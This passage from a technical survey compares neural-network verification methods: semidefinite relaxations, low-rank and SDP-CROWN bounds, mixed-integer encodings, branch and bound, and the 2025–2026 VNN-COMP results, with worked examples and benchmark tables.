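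First-order methods are less accurate, though, and they rely on heuristic rules to set step sizes and decide when to stop. Ueda and colleagues expect a missing interior to harm them more than it harms interior-point methods. Trial vectors never give a value below the true smallest eigenvalue, so an estimate that hasn't converged makes $\delta$ too small. The final bound is therefore proven only if the last eigenvalue calculation includes a rigorous error limit.

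### Splitting the matrix along the layers

The layerwise program of Batten and colleagues uses the same interior-point solver on smaller matrices. In the earlier example with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, this cuts the computation needed for factorisation to about a third by the cubic rule. Each additional layer adds one more small matrix, so the computation grows in proportion to depth.

Splitting helps much less with wide layers. The first hidden layer of the 65,000-neuron network has 32,768 neurons and the next has 8,192, so the matrix for this pair would have 40,961 rows. Splitting also drops constraints between distant layers, and in the table above it fails at a slightly smaller depth than the original program.

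### Low-rank factorisation

Burer and Monteiro proposed replacing the matrix $G$ with a product $YY^\top$, where $Y$ has as many rows as $G$ but only $r$ columns. This product is always positive semidefinite. With $r=2$, a matrix $G$ with 1,285 rows can be stored as 2,570 numbers instead of 826,255. In the vector picture, the rows of $Y$ are the vectors that represent the neurons, and $r$ is their dimension.

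Factorising makes the problem non-convex, so it can have local optima that are not global. The neuron on $[-1,3]$ shows this with the new objective $y-\tfrac12x$, whose true maximum is 1.5, at $x=3$. When $Y$ has one column, it can represent only actual inputs. A search that starts at $x=-1$ has the value 0.5 and cannot improve it by a small step, because the objective falls until $x=0$. This value is below the true maximum, so it is not a valid upper bound.

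A second column lets the vectors leave the line along $\vec e$, so the search can follow the upper edge of the lifted set, where the objective equals $\tfrac12\sqrt{2x+3}$ and rises steadily from 0.5 to 1.5. Extra columns often remove false optima in this way, but a small fixed number isn't guaranteed to.

A solver can check a solution by using its multipliers to build the S-procedure's remainder matrix. If that matrix is positive semidefinite, the solution is globally optimal and its value is a proven bound. At $x=3$ the check succeeds:

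$$1.5-\bigl(y-\tfrac12x\bigr)=\tfrac18(x+1)(3-x)+\tfrac13y(x-y)+\tfrac13\bigl(y-\tfrac x2-\tfrac32\bigr)^2+\tfrac1{24}(x-3)^2.$$

If the check fails and only one set of multipliers fits the solution, the solution is not optimal. The solver can add a column, use an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue to choose the next direction, and continue.

In Zhang's two-column solver, a local optimum that meets the first- and second-order conditions is globally optimal and represents a real input if the input's entries in the second column are all zero. Those entries can all be zero at such an optimum only when the relaxation is exact. The solver took 15 to 60 minutes per problem on a small convolutional network.

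Chiu and Zhang later developed a low-rank solver for networks where the relaxation is loose. In the 2025 comparison by Chiu and colleagues, the solver took about 18 minutes per image on a network with two layers of 100 neurons and was too slow for all the larger networks.

### Factorising the doubly nonnegative relaxation

Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, applied two-column factorisation to the doubly nonnegative relaxation of Brown and colleagues. They also required every entry of $YY^\top$ to be nonnegative.

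These sign conditions complicate the check because many of them hold with equality at once, so many different sets of multipliers fit the same solution. A negative eigenvalue in the remainder matrix may then mean only that the solver returned an unsuitable set. Zhang and colleagues therefore search all the valid sets for the one that maximises the remainder matrix's smallest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is nonnegative, the solution is globally optimal. The search can stop at the first suitable set, but it is itself a semidefinite program with a matrix as large as the one the factorisation was meant to avoid.

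The tests used 100 random two-input networks for each architecture. The factorised solver found the global optimum of the relaxation in 95% of cases on networks with ten hidden neurons, and in 84% to 100% of cases depending on the architecture. The relaxation itself was exact in all but two instances, and most of the solver's answers were within $10^{-4}$ of the exact value. The standard semidefinite bound, by contrast, loosened as the networks grew. In 0.075% of cases, the solver's value matched the exact one but the search for multipliers timed out.

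The evidence on speed is weaker. Zhang and colleagues timed both solvers on networks with $k$ layers of $k$ neurons, with every weight equal to 1 and a single point as the input set. The interior-point solver ran out of memory at $k=11$ (121 hidden neurons). The factorised solver was slower on small networks, but its time grew much more slowly with network size. The times exclude the check, and a problem with only one possible input is unusually easy. Nobody has yet shown that the method can produce proven bounds for larger networks faster than a direct solver.

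### SDP-CROWN

Chiu and colleagues use the relaxation to derive a formula for a linear bound, so they don't have to solve a semidefinite program. They insert the formula into α-CROWN, a verifier that passes linear bounds backwards through the network.

Take one layer of ReLUs whose pre-activations $x$ lie in a ball with centre $\hat x$ and radius $r$. The verifier has a vector of output weights $c$ and wants a linear function of $x$ that never exceeds $c^\top\max(0,x)$. For any slope vector $g$ and any $\lambda>0$, the bound is

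$$c^\top\max(0,x)\ \ge\ g^\top x-\tfrac12\Bigl[\lambda\bigl(r^2-\|\hat x\|^2\bigr)+\tfrac1\lambda\sum_i\varphi_i^2\Bigr],$$

$$\varphi_i=\min\{0,\ s_i,\ c_i-s_i\}\qquad\text{with}\quad s_i=g_i+\lambda\hat x_i.$$

Chiu and colleagues derive this from the dual of the semidefinite relaxation, but the S-procedure alone gives a shorter proof. Inside the ball, $\tfrac\lambda2(\|x-\hat x\|^2-r^2)$ is never positive, so adding it to $c^\top\max(0,x)-g^\top x$ never increases the value. The result is a sum with one term per neuron. Each term is quadratic in $x_i$ on either side of zero, and its minimum, apart from constants, is $-\varphi_i^2/(2\lambda)$.

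If the ball is centred at zero, the best $\lambda$ turns the offset, the part of the bound that does not depend on $x$, into

$$-r\,\bigl\|\min\{c-g,\ g,\ 0\}\bigr\|_2.$$

No larger offset is valid for the same slope, because this offset is the minimum of $c^\top\max(0,x)-g^\top x$ over the ball. The function is linear in each coordinate on either side of zero, so putting each coordinate on the side where the function falls fastest gives the minimum.

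Methods that put a box around the ball use the sum of the absolute values in place of the Euclidean length. For $n$ neurons, the sum can be up to $\sqrt n$ times the length, and this is the most that the offset can improve. (One passage in the paper says "at least" $\sqrt n$, which contradicts its own theorem.)

The earlier example of 100 neurons on a unit ball reaches this limit. To bound the sum of the outputs from above, we set every $c_i=-1$ and every $g_i=-\tfrac12$. The box gives an offset of −50 and the ball gives −5. The linear part adds another −5 to each, which gives the earlier upper bounds of 55 and 10. For neurons with positive weights $c_i$, both offsets are zero, so the new formula gives no improvement.

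The formula can be loose when the ball is not centred at zero. For example, the interval $[-1,3]$ is a ball with centre 1 and radius 2. For the objective $y-0.75x$, the best choice of $\lambda$ is $\tfrac14$, which gives a bound of 0.875, the same as the original one-neuron certificate. The triangle relaxation gives the exact maximum, 0.75, so a verifier should also use the interval bounds. The paper includes an extension that does this.

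The verifier adjusts one value of $\lambda$ per layer by gradient ascent, together with α-CROWN's own parameters. Every positive $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, so stopping early only makes the bound looser.

Chiu and colleagues tested the method on 200 images per network. The table gives the share of images certified and the average time per image. GCP-CROWN strengthens linear bounds with cuts and branching.

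| Network | Survived attack | SDP-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Product of norms | Low-rank solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 100 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 41% (173 s) | 29% | 53% (18 min) |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 84.5% | 81.5% (12 s) | 19.5% (248 s) | 77.5% | – |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 84% | 79.5% (88 s) | 0% (309 s) | 77% | – |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 59.5% | 49.5% (16 s) | 3% (290 s) | 33% | – |
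| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 6% (286 s) | 47.5% | – |

The last network has 2.47 million parameters. SDP-CROWN came within about ten percentage points of the attack on all the convolutional networks, but it certified far fewer images than the low-rank solver on the small fully connected network. Chiu and colleagues had retrained all the networks to have a small Lipschitz bound, which also explains why the crude product of norms does so well.

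### Networks without a small Lipschitz constant

SDP-CROWN needs a ball around the pre-activations of every layer. A weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid, which may be much longer in some directions than in others. The smallest ball around such an ellipsoid contains many points that the layer cannot produce.

Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, keep the ellipsoid. Its semidefinite relaxation requires a multiplier $\sigma$ at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of a dense matrix $M$, which the verifier would have to recompute at every step. They replace this condition with

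$$\sigma\ \ge\ M_{ii}+\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{l_j}{l_i}\,|M_{ij}|\qquad\text{for every row } i,$$

where the positive numbers $l_i$ are further parameters to optimise. For the matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), equal $l_i$ require $\sigma\ge6$, while $l=(2,1)$ requires only $\sigma\ge5$, the true largest eigenvalue. The condition ignores the signs of the entries, so it can be far too strict for a dense matrix with mixed signs. In convolutional layers most entries of $M$ are zero, which limits the loss and allows fast computation. Once $\sigma$ satisfies these inequalities, the resulting bound holds for any choice of the remaining multipliers, so this method is also safe to stop early.

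The next table compares the two versions on networks trained without Lipschitz regularisation. The last column adds branch and bound.

| Network | Survived attack | Original SDP-CROWN | Affine-image version | With branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 98% | 42% (8 s) | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.5% | 33% (8 s) | 90.5% (4 s) | 96.5% (7 s) |
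| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 75.5% | 34.5% (7 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 63.5% | 9% (8 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) |

The product of norms certified no images on these unregularised networks, which are also more accurate than the regularised ones. Both unregularised MNIST networks classify 98.5% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 79% for the regularised 2 × 100 network. But the unregularised networks have fewer than 7,000 neurons each. The new version certified 66.5% of images on the large CIFAR-10 network, in under 8 seconds each, but that network is regularised. No published result yet covers a network that is both large and unregularised.

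Chiu and colleagues did not run a full semidefinite solver for comparison, although these networks are below the limit of 10,000 neurons. However, their results cast doubt on an earlier comparison. They reused the regularised 2 × 100 network with the same perturbation radius, and their attack failed on only 50.5% of the images. In the 2025 table, the low-rank solver is listed as certifying 53%. If both papers used the same 200 images, as the matching results of the other verifiers suggest, at least five images have both a certificate and a successful attack. For each of these images, either the certificate or the attack must be wrong. Numerical error could produce false certificates, as could a low-rank solution that nobody had checked for global optimality, but neither paper discusses the conflict.

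## When is an exact mixed-integer method the better choice?

An exact method eventually settles every query, though it may take impractically long, whereas a semidefinite bound can stay inconclusive however long the solver runs. The standard exact formulation is a mixed-integer program (MIP), an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

### One 0/1 variable per unstable neuron

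For an unstable neuron with pre-activation bounds $l<0<u$, the MIP adds a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1, and imposes

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le x-l\,(1-a).$$

If $a=1$, the last inequality becomes $y\le x$. Together with $y\ge x$ this gives $y=x$, and $y\ge0$ then requires $x\ge0$. If $a=0$, the first and third inequalities give $y=0$, and $y\ge x$ then requires $x\le0$. The two cases together are exactly the graph of the ReLU over $[l,u]$. The rest of the network is linear, so for a box input the verification problem is a linear program with one 0/1 variable per unstable neuron.

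For the neuron on $[-1,3]$, the objective $y-0.75x$ equals $0.25x$ when $a=1$ and $-0.75x$ when $a=0$. Both cases have a maximum of 0.75, the true value.

A solver starts by letting $a$ take any value between 0 and 1. The last two inequalities then require $a\ge y/u$ and $1-a\ge(y-x)/|l|$. A suitable $a$ exists exactly when

$$\frac yu+\frac{y-x}{|l|}\ \le\ 1,$$

which rearranges to the upper edge of the triangle relaxation. On $[-1,3]$ the triangle already gives 0.75, so the solver can stop there. The maximum network on the unit box takes one more step, because the triangle gives 1.5 there. Splitting on $a$ gives the true maximum of 1 in both cases.

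### What loose bounds do to the search

The exact answer is the same for any valid $l$ and $u$, but looser bounds weaken the relaxation. Suppose the verifier uses $-4\le x\le 6$ in the encoding for the neuron whose input lies in $[-1,3]$. The maximum of $y-0.75x$ is still 0.75 when $a$ must be 0 or 1, but it rises to 2.55 when $a$ can be fractional. At $x=0$ the relaxation allows outputs up to $u|l|/(u+|l|)$, which doubles when both bounds double.

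Loose bounds also make stable neurons look unstable, and each such neuron adds a 0/1 variable. Bounds that are too narrow are worse because the solver could certify a false property. For example, with $u=2$, the encoding would exclude $x=3$.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake put much of their effort into the bounds. They used interval arithmetic first and ran linear programs only for neurons that remained unstable. In the 2019 version of their paper, they calculated the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier for pixel changes of up to 0.1. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and certified all the others. They also handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, most of them stable. These were large advances at the time, but today's verifiers are faster.

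### Branch and bound

To prove that a margin is positive, the solver first computes a lower bound from the relaxation. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. If an attack or the relaxed solution yields an actual input with a negative margin, the property is false. Otherwise the solver picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into the cases $a=0$ and $a=1$, and computes a bound for each. It discards every case with a positive bound and splits the others again.

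Once a case fixes every neuron, its relaxation is exact, so the search must end. With $k$ unstable neurons, there can be $2^k$ such cases and $2^{k+1}-1$ relaxations in total.

The six-neuron network on the unit disc shows how the search can end much sooner. Its output is $|w_1\cdot v|+|w_2\cdot v|+|w_3\cdot v|$ for three unit vectors at 120° to one another, and its true maximum is 2. Fixing the sign of one $w_i\cdot v$ settles two neurons at once. If the solver recomputes the tightest pre-activation bounds after each split, the triangle relaxation gives the following upper bounds:

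| Signs fixed | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| $w_1\cdot v\ge0$ | 2.928 |
| $w_1\cdot v\ge0$ and $w_2\cdot v\le0$ | 2.598 |
| $w_1\cdot v\ge0$ and $w_2\cdot v\ge0$ | 2 |
| All three | 2 |

The cases with $w_1\cdot v\le0$ are mirror images and have the same bounds. In the fourth row, two signs are enough because the three numbers add up to zero, so the last cannot be positive. The search is longest when the threshold is close to the true maximum. The solver needs three relaxations to prove that the output stays below 2.95, seven for 2.7, and eleven for 2.05. The worst case for six neurons is 127.

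A low input dimension also limits the number of cases. Each first-layer neuron divides the input space along a hyperplane, and in few dimensions these hyperplanes cannot create every combination of signs. The collision avoidance networks have five inputs and 50 neurons per layer, so the first layer creates at most 2,369,936 regions, compared with $2^{50}\approx10^{15}$ combinations of signs. For an image with 784 pixels, the input dimension imposes no such limit in practice.

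### A stronger encoding

The basic encoding uses only the range of $x$. Anderson and co-authors strengthened it by using the individual inputs. Let the neuron compute $x=\sum_i w_iv_i+b$, and let $m_i$ and $M_i$ be the smallest and largest values of $w_iv_i$ on the input box. For every subset $I$ of the inputs, they add

$$y\ \le\ \sum_{i\in I}\bigl(w_iv_i-m_i(1-a)\bigr)+\sum_{i\notin I}M_i\,a+b\,a.$$

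This inequality holds for both values of $a$. If $a=1$, every term in the two sums is at least $w_iv_i$, so the right-hand side is at least $x$, which equals $y$. If $a=0$, every term is nonnegative and $y=0$. When $l$ and $u$ come from interval arithmetic, the empty subset gives $y\le ua$ and the full subset gives $y\le x-l(1-a)$. The basic encoding therefore uses two of the $2^n$ inequalities for a neuron with $n$ inputs.

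For the maximum network, the two remaining subsets give the upper bounds that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues obtained by eliminating $a$, so the solver no longer has to branch.

Here too the solver adds inequalities only as needed. It finds the most violated one by choosing the smaller of two terms for each input. The complete set gives the tightest possible relaxation for one neuron whose inputs lie in a box, but it doesn't describe how several neurons behave together, so the solver still has to branch on a large network.

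### The competition results of 2025 and 2026

The leading exact verifiers rarely give a whole network to a general-purpose MIP solver. They keep the branching but replace each linear program with linear bounds that a GPU can compute for many cases at once. Verifiers of this kind led the yearly competition in both 2025 and 2026, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues.

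α,β-CROWN won in both years. It combines α-CROWN's adjustable linear bounds with β-CROWN's treatment of splits. A split adds a constraint such as $x\ge0$, and the verifier attaches a multiplier β to it, much as in the S-procedure. Any nonnegative β gives a valid bound. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN still uses the encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, with its own pre-activation bounds.

In 2026 the main track had 3,373 instances, each with one network, one property and a time limit. The proposers set the limits, often between 20 seconds and a few minutes. α,β-CROWN ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and one graphics processor, and solved 3,164 instances (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. The 2025 winner solved 2,575 instances, but from a different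 and smaller set of benchmarks, so comparing the two totals is a poor way to measure progress.

The table gives results for some benchmarks built on ReLU networks. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack and then α-CROWN, without branching. The table gives the average where the limits varied.

| Benchmark | Time limit | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance, 300 ReLUs | 116 s | 100% | 49.5% |
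| Networks that encode 3-SAT formulas | 100 s | 100% | 65% |
| ReLUSplitter, with extra unstable neurons | 180 s | 100% | 43.3% |
| Seven layers of 250 neurons | 30 s | 84.4% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 100 s | 80% | 16.5% |
| Networks trained for certification | 360 s | 63.3% | 18.3% |
| VGG-16, 138 million parameters | 1,200 s | 100% | – |

The difference between the last two columns only roughly measures what branching adds, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. The CIFAR-100 benchmark's proposers had also removed the images that a simple linear bound could certify, and all of SuperSimple's successes there were counterexamples.

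The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the table has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its instances. Some of these instances allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves few neurons unstable. In 2017, some instances of the collision avoidance benchmark ran for days without finishing, but α,β-CROWN now solves many of them in about two seconds. With Khalife and colleagues' block constraints, a solver needed about 40 minutes to bound all five outputs of one collision avoidance network, although these bounds provide more information than a yes-or-no answer.

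Exact search still fails on some properties of networks trained for certification. Before the competition, the benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each property. It timed out on 5% of them overall, and on 1.3% to 14.3% depending on the network. Two of the classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10 to withstand changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% of images for the standard network and timed out on 6.6%. For a wider version, it certified 60.3% and timed out on 14.3%. The standard network's true robust accuracy could be from 66.0% to 72.6%, and the wider network's from 60.3% to 74.6%, so these results don't establish which is more robust.

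Instances counted as "solved" in these statistics are also not always proven, because the organisers accept a claimed proof unless some tool finds a valid counterexample. One entry, SobolBox, samples inputs and searches for the extremes of the output. Its developer states that its positive answers are unsound, but 204 of them are still listed as proofs in the 2026 results.

None of the 13 entrants in the 2026 competition describes its entry as using semidefinite programming. But almost all the benchmarks use boxes as input sets, so the competition hardly tests Euclidean balls, where semidefinite bounds have their largest advantage.

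### Semidefinite bounds compared with exact optima

Few experiments compare a semidefinite bound with the exact optimum. The DeepSDP experiments include exact values only for networks with up to two hidden layers, where the MIP already took about three times as long as the semidefinite program. Brown and colleagues, and later Zhang and colleagues, also made the comparison, but only on random networks small enough for a MIP to solve.

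Most other studies compare certificates with attacks. Some images are neither certified nor successfully attacked, either because the bound is loose or because the attack is weak, and only an exact method can determine which.

### Branching on semidefinite relaxations

A tighter bound lets the solver discard cases earlier. For the six-neuron network, the plain semidefinite bound is 2.121 before any split. It is still 2.121 after the sign of $w_1\cdot v$ is fixed, but it falls to 2 in every case that fixes two signs. The number of relaxations needed to prove that the output stays below a threshold is then:

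| Threshold | Triangle relaxation | Semidefinite relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.95 | 3 | 1 |
| 2.7 | 7 | 1 |
| 2.2 | 11 | 1 |
| 2.05 | 11 | 7 |

In larger examples, the choice of relaxation can greatly affect the number of cases. Suppose we want to prove that the sum of the outputs never exceeds 11 in the earlier example, where 100 neurons each receive one coordinate of a vector in the unit ball. The semidefinite bound of 10 proves this without any splits. With triangles, a case that leaves $r$ neurons undecided has a bound of at least $(r+\sqrt r)/2$, which is above 11 once $r$ reaches 18. Fixing the sign of one coordinate does not narrow the range of any other, so every case must fix at least 83 neurons, and there are at least $2^{83}\approx10^{25}$ cases.

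The triangle bound can also be tighter than the plain semidefinite bound. For 100 independent copies of the neuron on $[-1,3]$, the triangle bound on the summed objective $y-0.75x$ is exact, at 75. The plain semidefinite bound is 87.5, and each split lowers it by only 0.125. Using this bound to prove that the sum stays below 76 would require fixing at least 92 neurons in every case. Adding the triangle's upper edges to the semidefinite program closes this gap, so a search with semidefinite bounds should always include them.

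Verifiers can also divide the input set instead of fixing neurons. *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (2021) derives a rule for choosing which coordinate to divide. If the relaxed input stays close to the true worst case, the largest possible error grows with the largest absolute value among the input bounds, so the rule divides the coordinate with that bound. Brown and colleagues consider Ma and Sojoudi's nonconvex cuts equivalent to spatial branch and bound, another branching search, which divides the ranges of continuous variables.

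Halving every input range once gives 32 parts for five inputs but $2^{784}$ for an MNIST image. Dividing the input also has no natural end point, whereas splitting on neurons makes every case linear after finitely many steps.

A solver that keeps splitting until it finds a rank-one solution may split more often than necessary. Brown and colleagues point out that a solution of their relaxation is exact whenever its matrix is completely positive, even if its rank is above one. Splitting further cannot improve the bound in that case, but this is difficult to exploit because testing for complete positivity is hard in general.

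The main obstacle is the time each relaxation takes, as the 2023 experiments by Lan and colleagues showed. The affine-image version of SDP-CROWN avoids this delay because it needs no semidefinite solver. Chiu and colleagues inserted it into α,β-CROWN's search in 2026. Each new case starts from the multipliers of the case it came from, so it needs only a few more optimisation steps. They also keep the multipliers of the term that takes longest to compute fixed at their initial values, so they compute that term only once. Both shortcuts are safe because the bound holds for any valid multipliers.

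The next table shows the share of images left undecided, meaning the attack failed but the verifier found no proof. All input sets are Euclidean balls, and the two methods with branching had 150 seconds per image.

| Network | β-CROWN | Affine-image bounds alone | Affine-image bounds with branching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 100, regularised | 11.5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, regularised | 84% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
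| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, regularised | 66.5% | 6% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4, adversarial training | 40.5% | 15.5% | 11% |

β-CROWN is a complete method, yet it left most images undecided on the two large networks. Chiu and colleagues had already explained this in the first SDP-CROWN paper. Branching is effective for small balls because few neurons are unstable. For larger balls there are too many, and the looseness from the surrounding box adds to the problem. Completeness is of little practical value when the search can examine only a tiny part of its cases.

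### Exact in real arithmetic only

Proofs by exact verifiers usually concern a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after every operation. Take

$$f(v)=\max(0,\,v+10^8)-10^8.$$

In real arithmetic, $f(v)=v$ for every $v$ between ½ and 1, so an exact verifier can prove that the output is at least ½. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near $10^8$ are 8 apart, so $v+10^8$ rounds to $10^8$ and the program outputs 0. Trained networks do not normally have such large weights, but much smaller rounding errors can change the answer when the margin is close to zero.

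The competition's organisers encountered this problem in 2025, when they ran the same counterexamples on different hardware and sometimes got different outputs, so that an input violated the property on one machine but not on another. They published two sets of results, one requiring an exact violation and the other allowing a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of answers they counted as incorrect rose from 62 to 495. Most of the increase came from SobolBox, but the total for the other tools also rose, from 7 to 58.

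With a tolerance, a proof and a counterexample can both be correct, because a property may hold exactly but fail once the tolerance is applied. To address this, the organisers in 2026 specified which software evaluates counterexamples and required inputs to meet the specification exactly. If an output violates the property only up to a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool still receives full points, but its answer can't invalidate another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on how the reference software rounds.

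The solver's arithmetic is another source of error. MIP solvers usually accept $a$ if it is within about $10^{-5}$ of a whole number. If $u=1000$, the inequality $y\le ua$ then lets an inactive neuron output 0.01. This can produce a false counterexample, which is easy to detect by running the network on the input. Rounding may also lead the solver to discard a case whose true margin is slightly negative, and the resulting false proof is harder to detect.

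Semidefinite solvers have similar problems, as the corrections for negative eigenvalues showed. One remedy is to accept a certificate only if its margin exceeds a proven bound on the rounding error. PyRAT, which placed third in 2026, is designed to account for rounding when it runs on a CPU. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Choosing a method

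An attack is usually the natural first step because it takes little time, and any counterexample it finds makes further verification unnecessary. If the attack fails, the choice of method depends mainly on the number of unstable neurons and the shape of the input set.

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Few unstable neurons | MIP | The search is short and the result is exact. |
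| Few inputs, as in collision avoidance | Branch and bound with linear bounds | The inputs allow relatively few combinations of signs. |
| Large network, changes limited per pixel | Branch and bound on a graphics processor | Full semidefinite programs are too large, and the triangle suits boxes. |
| A few hundred neurons, many unstable, changes limited per pixel | Semidefinite program with product cuts, if branching times out | It uses dependence between neurons that the triangle ignores. |
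| Euclidean ball | Semidefinite-derived bounds, with branching if they fail | A box around the ball loosens every linear bound. |
| Deep network | Tighter pre-activation bounds before either method | Loose bounds weaken both relaxations and add unstable neurons. |
| Seconds per query | Linear or SDP-CROWN bounds without branching | Every intermediate result is already a valid bound. |
| Counterexample or exact optimum required | MIP or branch and bound | A semidefinite solution yields a worst-case input reliably only if it has rank one. |

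No fixed number of unstable neurons separates the rows. The 3-SAT networks have up to 100 inputs that must each be pushed to 0 or 1, and several tools solved all of them within the time limit, yet any search that relies on triangle relaxations fails on the 100-neuron example on the ball. A short trial run is more informative than the number of unstable neurons. If the bounds improve quickly over the first few splits, the search will probably finish. If they barely move, more time is unlikely to help, and a tighter relaxation is the better choice.
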